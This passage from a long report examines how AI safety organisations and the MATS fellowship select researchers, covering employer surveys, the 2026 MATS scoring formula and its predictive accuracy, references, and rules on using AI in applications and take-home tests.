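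The explanation doesn't fit every job, either. MATS found that some large organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get permission to add positions. MATS also distinguishes research at AI companies from *implementation*, building safety measures into the companies' products. An implementation engineer might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't practise this, and the companies mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ. Marek's blog post and an outside referee are unlikely to help him much with these jobs.

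### Research taste and the length of a trial

Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill for technical roles and the hardest to develop. This is his judgement of what interviewees told him, not a ranking they made. If he is right, employers have another reason to rely on references, because colleagues hear about experiments a researcher proposes and then drops, which the finished post may leave out.

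Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed pointed out that even a colleague may need longer than a three-month fellowship to judge a researcher's independence. One likely reason is that a good mentor corrects a poor plan at the weekly meeting, before it does any harm. Two fellows who differ in independence could then finish with equally good papers, and the difference would appear only when each had to choose the next project alone.

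Other organisations wanted a shorter, four-week trial purely for hiring. They accepted that it would produce less research, but thought it would let them screen four to five times as many people. The two preferences could be compatible, since a month may be enough to see whether someone can work within a particular team but not whether they can set their own direction.

Interviewees also thought some references were nearly worthless. One complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". They gave much more weight to references from AI safety researchers they knew, provided those researchers didn't praise everybody. MATS recommends that mentors give each departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

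### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

What a candidate should publish depends partly on the kind of researcher employers want. MATS studied this through 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (May 2024), yams (a username), Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. The interviewees were anonymous, and the paper combines their views without attributing any to individuals.

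| Type | Main strength | How to recognise one, according to yams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and uses the results to choose what to try next | Papers, code and timed programming tests |
| Connector | Turns theories about AI risk into new lines of experimental research | Conversations with several experts, usually over weeks |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, with enough technical knowledge to be useful as a researcher | Often management experience |

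Public work is most useful for identifying Iterators. If two researchers have spent the same time in academia and produced work of the same quality, yams and colleagues would consider the one with many more papers or code changes the better Iterator.

Iterators were also the type that most employers wanted in 2024. Safety teams at AI companies had long lists of experiments that they needed people to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff preferred Iterators too, while those with 10 to 30 put Amplifiers first because they needed managers. Few employers wanted Connectors. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and needed help testing them. One interviewee, asked whether an organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people didn't have very good ones.

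This was bad news for anyone whose public work was a new theory of alignment. Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, and yams and colleagues suspected there were too many inexperienced ones for the available jobs and funding. Marek's experiment on prompts is the kind of work an Iterator does. His invented follow-up on numbered lines is a better example because he used one result to decide what to test next.

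Readers raised two good objections. One reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Connectors often start organisations, so a survey of employers will understate their value to the field, though it may still accurately reflect how hard it is for them to find a job. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the study gave too little weight to research engineers, and said that managers were the team's most important hires at the time. yams agreed that managers mattered, and estimated that each one made it possible to hire five to ten more Iterators.

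In the 2025 interviews, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the everyday experimental work. Teichman commented that AI companies were beginning to look for a mixture of the two types, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". Kidd, by contrast, told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought Amplifiers would probably be the most sought after within a year or two.

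MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, and the people it interviewed that year disagreed about the future. Marek would be unwise to change his research to suit any of these forecasts, especially since a new project could take him months of evenings. But in all of them, running experiments will not be enough, so he has a reason to explain in his post why he ran each one.

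### Whether the advice conflicts

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers about their needs in technical research, policy and communications. The managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk, according to *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. BlueDot writes that candidates could show the necessary track record through "years of professional experience or a few impressive projects".

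That is encouraging for Marek, but the accompanying job profiles are less so. They describe a research lead who is a recognised expert with publications and collaborations, and an engineer who has shipped high-quality code in a demanding workplace. BlueDot compiled them from several conversations and presents them as illustrations. It gives no example of a project that could stand in for years of experience, and doesn't say how many managers would accept one. It ends by recommending its own course as a strong sign of motivation. This has some outside support, since BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes that leaders recommended to 80,000 Hours, but completing a course can't show that somebody does good research.

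BlueDot's managers wanted the same independence as the people MATS interviewed, and were apparently willing to look for it in finished projects. The surveys therefore differ more on what convinces employers than on what employers want. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that candidates need a strong piece of work with their name on it, enough technical skill, and references from trusted people, and that it is very hard to get ahead without all three.

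An employer might want both good public work and a reference. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them would do it well. Twelve of those 20 have published something impressive, and so have 12 of the other 80. Someone picked at random from these 24 has a 50 per cent chance of doing the job well, compared with 20 per cent for all applicants. That is a good reason to interview the 24, but an employer who needs to be 75 per cent sure before hiring would need more evidence, such as a reference.

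Suppose a trusted researcher who knows all 24 would recommend six of the 12 good candidates and one of the 12 others. A candidate with both impressive work and this recommendation would have about an 86 per cent chance of being good (six in seven). If the employer ignored public work and the researcher recommended the same proportions of good and other candidates among all 100 applicants, a recommended candidate would have about a 60 per cent chance. Recommendations from a professor who praised everybody would not change the chances. A more discerning referee's recommendation could be enough by itself, which is roughly what MATS's interviewees implied about colleagues they trust.

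Hiring doesn't always follow the order the advice suggests, in which a post gets someone like Marek noticed and a reference settles the decision. Anthropic checks fellowship applicants' references alongside the first application. Shah said DeepMind would interview anyone he recommended, so a reference can also get a candidate noticed. Hobbhahn, however, received invitations from people who had read his blog.

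Public work may also fail to get any attention. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a special projects job. Estimates of the time employers spend on an application ranged from 30 seconds, which is too short to read a long blog post, to about five minutes. Reading all 670 applications would take about 56 hours at five minutes each, and less than six hours at 30 seconds each.

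Advice to publish can also be vague. In the same interviews, someone with ten years of product experience said they had been told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count or who would value it. Marek has an easier task, because research employers describe in some detail the experiments and write-ups they like. He should still ask whom a project is meant to impress before he spends another four months on one.

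### From a blog post to a reference

Marek's post doesn't give him a referee, even if a well-known researcher likes it. The researcher could say that the experiment was sound, but not how quickly Marek works or how much help he needs, which are among the things MATS wants mentors to assess. A referee would need to have worked with him, if only on something small.

A fellowship is the clearest way to arrange this. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS fellows can leave with a reference from a senior researcher as well as a paper. But in the latest round before the interview, MATS accepted only about 7 per cent of the people who completed applications to particular mentors. Kidd said that experience in other programmes, including Pivotal, ERA and SPAR, can strengthen a later application to MATS. Public work can help Marek get into one of these, and a mentor there could become his first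 referee in the field.

He can also approach people directly. 80,000 Hours recommends conferences such as EA Global for meeting organisations, and Kidd encouraged candidates to email companies or contact hiring managers without waiting for a job advertisement. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda advised people who email busy researchers to be as concise as possible, because the reader could stop at any point. So Marek should put his finding in the first sentence and any personal background at the end.

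The email should ask for something that could turn into shared work. Suppose a research group has published a test of whether models admit to mistakes, and all its questions have numbered lines. Marek could write that numbering the lines made one model 23 percentage points more honest in his own experiment, and offer to check whether it affects the group's test. He would lose perhaps an hour if they didn't reply. If they agreed, he might spend six weeks of evenings on it, send them a disappointing first result, argue about what to try next, and rewrite part of their code. Someone in the group would then have seen him make several decisions and could answer an employer's questions honestly.

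Marek could also apply for a grant. Kidd suggested this to people who have a proposal they care deeply about, although the funders interviewed in 2024 preferred proposals within a few established research directions to speculative new ones. A grant would give him time, but he would still need someone to work with.

Public work has sometimes brought its author closer to people who could vouch for them. Rahtz's replication impressed Shah, and Rahtz's next paper had three co-authors at Berkeley. Boris's post about his failed projects led a reader to offer him introductions. But none of the surveys followed a group of candidates from their first posts to their first references, so nobody can say how often this works. Employers who rely on people they know will also miss some good candidates they don't know, even those who write careful emails.

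Until he finds a collaborator, Marek can make better use of his manager as a reference. The organisations BlueDot spoke to valued excellent work on similar projects outside AI safety, and the manager has watched Marek work for years. The manager could say that Marek took over a payroll system nobody understood, needed help twice in six months, and reported his own mistake before anyone else noticed it. That would be more useful to an employer who has never met the manager than hearing that Marek is brilliant.

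## Which applicants MATS mentors chose in 2026

The employer surveys recorded what people wanted but didn't count whom they chose. The fullest account of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows is a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. They are unsigned and hosted outside MATS's website, and MATS doesn't mention them on its application page. Their stated purpose is to evaluate the 2026 round and help design the next one. Someone with access to MATS's records probably produced them, because they are very detailed and even describe a bug in the application form. The technical notes refer to an instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did much of the work. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely on.

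### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for all tracks together:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
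| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A stream *ranks* an applicant by putting them on its ordered list of people it would take. The 63 ranked applicants who got no offer went on a waiting list. In the end, 108 people accepted, and 40 of them joined their first-choice stream.

Mentors had no part in the largest cut, which eliminated 1,187 of the people who had passed the first screen, mostly because language models had given them low scores. In earlier rounds, each stream reviewed its own applicants, so a mentor who liked a particular kind of blog post could look for applicants who wrote that kind. In 2026, those applicants first had to score well with a grader that had no information about the mentor's preferences.

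A language model also gave each stream a recommendation on its applicants, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". It had recommended advancing the applicant in 251 of the 257 rankings that could be compared with its advice, according to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*. The model was likely to match most rankings because it recommended advancing 91 per cent of all applications to streams. Only 3 per cent of its recommendations to advance led to a ranking, so mentors still had to do nearly all of the choosing among the applicants who reached them.

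### The score for empirical research

About three quarters of applicants chose the Empirical track, alone or with others. For them, the language model's marks produced one number:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant. Technical execution has three parts of its own:

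Technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS chose these weights by judgement rather than by fitting them to past results, as its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* explains. For applicants to the policy and governance tracks, MATS replaced technical execution with analytical communication in the score.

Suppose Marek applies along with Lena, an invented ecologist with a doctorate and several good papers on mathematical models of fish stocks, who has never studied AI. The total runs from 0 to 4, so suppose the grader also marks each part out of 4.

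| | Marek | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 2 | 4 |
| Relevance | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| ML engineering | 2 | 1 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 4 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| **Score** | **2.36** | **2.21** |

Marek's technical execution comes to 2.6, so his score is 1.00 + 0.91 + 0.45 = 2.36. Lena's technical execution comes to 1.6, so her score is 1.20 + 0.56 + 0.45 = 2.21. She is a much better researcher but finishes behind him because she loses 0.80 points to the relevance multiplier.

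Without his project, Marek might get 1 for research skills and 1 for ML engineering, and a grader would probably call his payroll work distant. His score would then be about 1.5. In the real round, empirical applicants who reached mentors averaged 2.46, and a group that included nearly all of those who didn't averaged 1.78. On these invented marks, the project raises Marek's score from well below the second average to just below the first.

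Lena might gain almost as much from a project that is worse than Marek's. Another paper on fish wouldn't raise her score, since her research mark is already the maximum. A small alignment project would add 0.50 if it persuaded the grader to label her experience adjacent, or 0.80 if the label became direct. It is unclear whether one project would be enough to change the label. But the formula gives the most to strong researchers from other fields who can show that their skills transfer, while most advice about public work is aimed at beginners.

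Public work could therefore affect the marks for research skills, relevance and ML engineering, and the mark for software engineering if the applicant doesn't have a job like Marek's. It would do little for the mathematics mark. It might help the soft skills mark if graders count clear writing, but the analyses don't define that mark.

MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives the best clue to the grading criteria. A language model read each applicant's résumé and account of their experience and put each skill into one of three classes. In simplified form, "familiar" meant that the applicant had met the subject but showed no sign of using it, "applied" meant concrete use in a project or job, and "expert" meant long experience with strong evidence, such as publications or leadership. Marek's experiment should move him from familiar to applied if he describes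 it in the text that the model reads, but one blog post is unlikely to earn anyone an expert rating.

### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

The analyses use AUC (area under the curve) to evaluate the score. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, counting a tie as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

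For example, suppose that mentors rank two applicants, who scored 3.0 and 2.4, and don't rank four others, who scored 2.7, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.1. Pairing each ranked applicant with each unranked one gives eight pairs. The ranked applicant has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 0.88. If only applicants with scores above 2.0 had reached the mentors, the ranked applicant would have the higher score in three of the four remaining pairs. The AUC would fall to 0.75, although the mentors' judgement and everybody's scores would be the same.

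MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 for the 791 who applied to streams. The higher figure mainly reflects the cut-off. The other 892 got no ranking and most had low scores, so including them makes the score look like an excellent predictor of mentors' choices, even though mentors may never have seen those applicants.

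Even 0.68 may be slightly too high. Judging by the last stage each person reached, only 638 empirical applicants got to mentors. If the other 153 applied to streams but no mentor read their applications, the cut-off affects the 0.68 figure too.

With an AUC of 0.68, the score is a useful but limited predictor of which applicants streams ranked. Streams ranked 29 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth of empirical applicants and about 2 per cent of the lowest three fifths. So a high score was close to a requirement for most applicants, but most of the top fifth still went unranked.

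The score is even less decisive among applicants who have already reached mentors. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile of that group, on the grounds that streams almost never rank them. But in its own table, streams ranked 19 per cent of the lowest tenth, 7 per cent of the second and 30 per cent of the third. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table. Some of these low scorers may have come through Nanda's separate process or another route that bypasses the score, but that would be a reason to keep those routes open.

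One of those routes was a coding test. Fourteen people whom the score had stopped got through because their coding results were in the top tenth, and streams ranked five of them, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 61 per cent. They averaged 2.55, slightly more than empirical applicants who reached mentors, so they can't have been weak candidates on paper. (Whether coding tests predict later performance is another matter.)

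The weights were also fitted to data from the 480 applicants with complete marks, 65 of whom streams had ranked. The weight on relevant research skills rose from 0.50 in the real formula to 0.57, and mathematics rose from 0.07 to 0.23. Soft skills fell from 0.15 to 0.05, and ML engineering fell from 0.175 to zero. The new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, with heavily overlapping margins of error, even though they had the advantage of being tested on the same applicants used to fit them.

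ML engineering may still matter, because a skill can look unimportant among people who were admitted partly for having it. The result for research skills is more convincing, because the same effect should have made them look less important too. Marek would probably help his application more by improving his experiment than by adding another machine-learning library to his résumé.

### A test of engineering that MATS didn't set

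Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that set its own five-hour engineering task. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the task results of the 87 people who completed it with their composite scores. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The mark for software engineering had the highest correlation, at 0.15, but its margin of error also included zero.

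Everyone who took the task had already passed several rounds of selection, so their scores were close together and a strong correlation was unlikely. The result is still awkward for applicants who hope that a good description of their engineering will be enough. Streams could see differences in five hours of work that the language model's marks barely reflected. The joint stream took six of the 87, and those six averaged 32 on the task, compared with about 22 for those it turned down after the test.

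### The research-taste test

Many empirical streams also used a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test had an AUC of 0.63 among the 393 applicants who took it, compared with 0.62 for the main score in the same group.

| Result on the research-taste test | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
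|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 (12%) |

The remaining 24, whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools, had a category of their own.

The test measured something the score missed. Their correlation was only 0.03, so an applicant with a thin record was about as likely to do well on the test as one with a long record. Someone like Marek should find that encouraging. But MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that combining the two raised the AUC only from 0.62 to 0.67, and the margin of error just included no improvement.

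Each stream decided whether to use the test, so about half of the empirical applicants who applied to streams never took it. Those who took it had higher scores on average (2.68 compared with 2.25), and streams ranked 26 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. The difference in ranking rates can't be attributed to taking the test, because the two groups already differed.

MATS also warns that the AUC of 0.63 is too high because participation was optional, but doesn't calculate by how much. The warning may not be right, because the AUC compares test-takers only with each other, and leaving out weaker applicants usually makes a predictor look worse, as it did with the main score. Because participation was optional, nobody knows how well the test would have sorted the people who didn't take it, or whether streams that didn't use it would have agreed with its results.

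The test results probably also influenced the mentors' choices. Mentors whose streams opted into the test presumably cared about the results, and they seem to have seen them, because the analyses describe them as disregarding the high marks of applicants flagged for AI misuse. If mentors ranked applicants by test result, the test would have an excellent AUC even if it measured something irrelevant to research. So the gap between 47 and 12 per cent shows that mentors' choices agreed with the test results, but not how much the results influenced those choices.

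For the winter 2027 round, MATS moved its standardised assessments ahead of the choice of streams. If every empirical applicant who reaches that stage takes the taste test, a later analysis could avoid most of the problem of optional participation, though not the circularity.

### References from AI safety organisations

MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts applicants' referees by where they work. Streams ranked 49 of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, or 19.6 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent of everyone else. This was the largest difference for any type of referee. Streams ranked 11.3 per cent of applicants with a referee from academic machine learning, compared with 7.1 per cent of those without one.

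Marek's manager would count as "other industry", the only referee type associated with a lower chance of being ranked. Streams ranked 4.4 per cent of applicants with such a referee and 9.2 per cent of those without. This gives Marek little reason to leave the manager out, because applicants whose referees all work in other industries have usually not worked in research.

An applicant with a referee at an AI safety organisation has probably already done a project there, taken part in a fellowship or worked closely with someone in the field, so mentors might have ranked them just as highly without reading the reference. Among the 791 empirical applicants who applied to streams, having such a referee predicted whether mentors ranked them with an AUC of only 0.57. The share with such a referee was about 14 percentage points higher among ranked applicants than among unranked ones. MATS's *D3 —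 Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in the previous cohort, this type of reference added nothing to predictions of mentors' later ratings once reviewers' marks were known.

These results fit what employers told MATS about trusting colleagues they know, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 19.6 and 7.2 per cent suggests. The results also measure only where a referee works, so a lukewarm reference from a safety researcher counts the same as an enthusiastic one. That difference would matter to an applicant deciding whom to ask.

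### What different research areas wanted

Mentors differed in ways the single score doesn't show. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams by subject and estimates how much each mark affected an applicant's chance of being ranked when the other marks stayed the same. In the table, a positive number means a higher mark went with a better chance.

| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | AI control and oversight |
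|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 of 604 | 60 of 699 | 59 of 627 |
| Relevant research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| ML engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely the marks vary. An interpretability applicant whose mathematics mark was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being ranked (e^1.16 ≈ 3.2). The same difference in software engineering marks raised the odds by about 60 per cent in control and oversight, but by less than 10 per cent in interpretability.

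These estimates are rough. Each comes from about 330 people with complete marks, most of whom no stream ranked, and the analyses give no margins of error. The negative number for soft skills in capability evaluations could easily be chance, since mentors seem unlikely to prefer people who communicate badly. The table also doesn't support the text's claim that control streams strongly disfavoured mathematics.

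Still, the differences for mathematics and software are large and make sense, because interpretability researchers spend much of their time on linear algebra, while control researchers build complicated systems in which one model monitors another. Marek would probably do better applying to control and evaluation streams than to interpretability ones. His topic also fits them better, which would keep his relevance multiplier from dropping.

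Individual streams varied even more. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the order in which each of 25 streams ranked people with the order of their scores. The correlations run from −0.60, where the stream tended to put lower scorers first, to +0.88. Most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer. With five people, a random order would produce a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, in either direction, about 35 per cent of the time, so the extremes don't prove much. But some mentors clearly wanted something else. One wrote in an online discussion that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily recognise, even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking. In his most recent round, he had chosen people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling pressure to produce anything visible. A long list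 of quick blog posts might count against an applicant to his stream.

### Public work as such

None of the 31 analyses compares applicants who had a public repository or blog post with applicants who had none. They also don't show whether mentors opened such links, whether a post made mentors more likely to rank an applicant, or whether a good post helped more than a mediocre one. Public work could have influenced the marks for research skills and engineering, but so could a degree, a job or a private project, and the marks don't separate these influences.

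In the 2026 application, the closest thing to a question about public work was a checklist of AI safety courses, programmes and organisations that applicants had taken part in. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* finds that the number of items ticked predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than chance. A year on one serious project counted the same as one short course. The analysis suggests replacing the list with a question about what applicants had built, published or contributed.

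A different question better predicted which applicants streams ranked. Applicants put a set of risks from AI in order, and MATS measured how closely their order matched a reference order. Streams ranked 15 per cent of the fifth of applicants who matched it most closely and 4 per cent of the fifth who matched it least. This could mean that understanding AI risk makes people better candidates, or that people who already move in AI safety circles know the expected answer.

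For two earlier cohorts, human reviewers rated each applicant's publication record. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, this rating was the strongest predictor of whether a fellow later published a paper. This result offers little encouragement to a first-time blogger, because people who have published papers tend to publish more, and the analysis covers only fellows whom mentors had already picked.

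MATS could answer Marek's question with fairly little effort. It could go through a few hundred old applications, record which ones linked to public work, and compare how often mentors ranked applicants who had similar scores but differed in whether they linked to such work. That wouldn't prove that the work caused the ranking, since people who finish projects may be better in other ways, but it would come much closer than the present analyses do.

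### Falling acceptance rates and better measures

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025 (about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage). In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 people, 5.7 per cent of applicants. This was a slight rise from 2025, though applicants may have been counted differently in the two years.

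Much of the recent pressure comes from growth in the number of applicants, which reached about 2,200 in summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. A lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself make selection better. If 2,000 unqualified applicants join the same 100 excellent ones, the rate falls sharply but the best possible cohort doesn't change. Marek also can't infer his own odds from the acceptance rate, because they depend far more on his score than on the average.

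Some people in the field think harder competition has made selection worse. In a public argument about MATS, one critic claimed that the typical fellow's quality had declined for several cohorts and that many fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He thought ambitious applicants had learned to look good on MATS's measures. A defender of the programme replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen, and that most mentors now cared more about doing research well than about strategy. According to MATS, the average rating from mentors barely changed over four cohorts, which supports neither side's claim about quality.

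The critic wanted ratings for each mentor over time. That would help, because average ratings can rise when a programme recruits mentors who rate more generously, even if its fellows are no better. The defender suggested a long-term study comparing the results of several training programmes, which could measure research quality more closely than a mentor's opinion after twelve weeks.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* makes the more basic objection that, without a comparison group, MATS may be presenting its skill at picking people as the effect of its training. Thirty per cent of the alumni who answered its survey said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined might have entered the field anyway.

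MATS could follow applicants who scored just above and just below the 2026 cut-off and compare how many in each group find research jobs. The two groups should be much alike, apart from the chance to reach mentors. Getting a clear result would take a long time, though. If a fifth of the people just above the cut-off join a stream, and the fellowship raises a person's chance of a job by 30 percentage points, the groups' job rates would differ by only 6 points. With 100 people in each group, a difference of that size would be easy to miss.

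## Public work made with AI assistance

Applicants to MATS in 2026 could use language models to write much of their application and of any project it described. An employer who opens Marek's repository can't assume that he wrote the code or that it took him long.

Suppose that a fifth of applicants are good enough for a job. A few years ago, 60 per cent of the good applicants and 10 per cent of the others could produce a tidy repository with code that reproduced its results, so an applicant with one had a 60 per cent chance of being good. If AI tools raise those shares to 95 and 80 per cent, the chance falls to about 23 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent for all applicants. The chance for an applicant without one falls from 10 per cent to about 6. On these invented numbers, Marek still needs such a repository, but it hardly distinguishes him from other applicants.

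### Anthropic's and Nanda's rules

In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic allowed no AI in its application process because it wanted to judge how well people communicated without it. By July, the company had replaced the ban with separate rules for each stage. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to draft their résumé and answers themselves, then use Claude to refine them. They must do take-home tests without Claude and live interviews without any AI, unless Anthropic tells them otherwise.

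Applicants may not, for example, ask Claude to write their answers to the application questions, which Anthropic expects would produce generic text about experiences they never had. They may write their own sentence about leading a software migration and ask Claude how to quantify its impact. So the rule for written answers helps keep them true to the applicant's experience, while the rule for tests and interviews lets Anthropic measure what the applicant can do alone.

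Neither rule mentions public work, so Marek could have built his whole repository with Claude before applying without breaking either one. But Anthropic asks candidates to be open about how they use AI in the hiring process, so he would probably be wise to state in the repository what Claude did.

Nanda takes nearly the opposite approach in his 12-hour research task. In his August 2025 call for applicants, he strongly recommended using language models for coding, writing and anything else, because he wants to see how well people do research with the tools they would use in practice. He suggested a free model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and supplied a large file of papers, tutorials and code to load into it. Applicants are responsible for the quality of the result, and he rejects documents that "read like LLM slop". This rule applies regardless of who wrote the sentences, so Marek could submit a paragraph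 that a model drafted if he had checked it and cut it to a third of its length.

Testing applicants with and without AI assistance can produce different rankings. Suppose Marek would score 60 on a coding test without a model and 85 with one, while another applicant would score 75 without and 80 with. Anthropic's usual rule would put the other applicant first, and Nanda's would put Marek first. The assisted score seems to reflect the job better if everybody there uses a model, but the unassisted score may better predict who will notice the model's mistakes. Google DeepMind expects most candidates to need coding agents in its engineering interviews, so anyone applying to both companies has to practise with and without AI.

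### The test that Claude kept passing

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test on which Anthropic allows applicants to use AI. He helps lead the team that makes the company's models run efficiently on its hardware. From early 2024, he gave applicants four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and over 1,000 people completed the test. It was especially useful for people with little on their CVs. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and their test results gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

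By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 could beat almost every human within the four hours. Hume found the point where the model began to struggle, started a new version from there, and cut the limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in two hours, and the person who set that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude.

A small example shows why the first defeat did less damage than the second. Suppose five applicants would score 50, 60, 70, 85 and 95 working alone. If a model scores 80, the first three do best by giving it the whole task, and the results are 80, 80, 80, 85 and 95. The test still identifies the top two. Once a model scores 95, all five applicants can score 95, so the test no longer separates them.

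Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted people to be able to stand out while using AI, as they would have to at work. Others suggested accepting only people who clearly beat Claude, but candidates typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, so he feared they would always be behind the model they were trying to steer. He built a harder test from a tricky problem in his own work. Claude solved that too, and he concluded that so many engineers had struggled with similar problems that the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

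The version he kept is a set of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language with no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide which tools are worth building. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, though he was sorry to lose a test that resembled the job.

If the same applies to public work, which is a guess, familiar projects lose their value first. A model may have been trained on dozens of versions of a well-known method, so reproducing one now shows less about a candidate than it did when Rahtz spent eight months on his replication. Marek's question about numbered lines is less likely to lose its value because fewer people have written about it.

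Anthropic also published the original test and invited people to email their code and a résumé if they could beat the best result Claude had achieved when Opus 4.5 launched. When Hume wrote, the fastest human with unlimited time was still well ahead of Claude. Few employers say so exactly what public work would interest them, although newer models may have made this target much easier to reach.

### Applicants flagged for using AI

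MATS reports that the 24 people it flagged for misusing AI on its research-taste test averaged 64.2 points, compared with 64.4 for the 55 applicants in the top category. But streams ranked only three of the 24, or 12 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of the top category. Ten of the 24 got a work test, an interview or a ranking.

The scores suggest that taste is hard to recognise from a written answer, because a person who relied on a model for the thinking could apparently score as well as the best applicants. Mentors probably turned most of the 24 down because of the flag, but those applicants may have had other weaknesses. The analysis doesn't explain how MATS detected the misuse, and some of the 55 may also have used a model without getting caught.

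MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 37 per cent of the 2,104 applicants it checked had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or more out of 1. The share of high scores ranged from 7 per cent for one writing sample to 51 per cent for a question on technical governance. On the question with the most answers, streams ranked 5.1 per cent of applicants whose text looked AI-written, compared with 9.7 per cent of those whose text looked human.

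That gap is smaller than it sounds because streams ranked few people in either group. The detector's AUC for predicting who got ranked was only 0.57 across everyone checked, and 0.55 among empirical applicants who applied to streams.

MATS acknowledges that it can't tell whether reviewers marked text down for sounding like AI or because it was worse. In its summary of all 31 analyses, however, MATS omits this caveat and states as fact that reviewers penalized AI-sounding text. It also recommends a more explicit policy on AI use, which is sensible in either case. MATS encourages applicants to use language models for understanding papers, brainstorming and learning, but its public description of the winter 2027 process gives no rule on using them in the tests, so applicants should check each test's instructions.

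An AI detector is a poor basis for judging an individual because it can mistake text edited with AI for text written by AI, especially when people who aren't native English speakers use AI to correct their grammar. An applicant who drafted an answer and then refined it with Claude, as Anthropic recommends, might get flagged.

MATS also used each person's highest score on any answer, so a single error could be enough to flag someone. If the detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of human-written answers, and these errors were independent, someone who wrote five answers without help would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.98⁵). A low score is also of limited use, because it can't show who had the ideas.

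### Why experience matters more with AI

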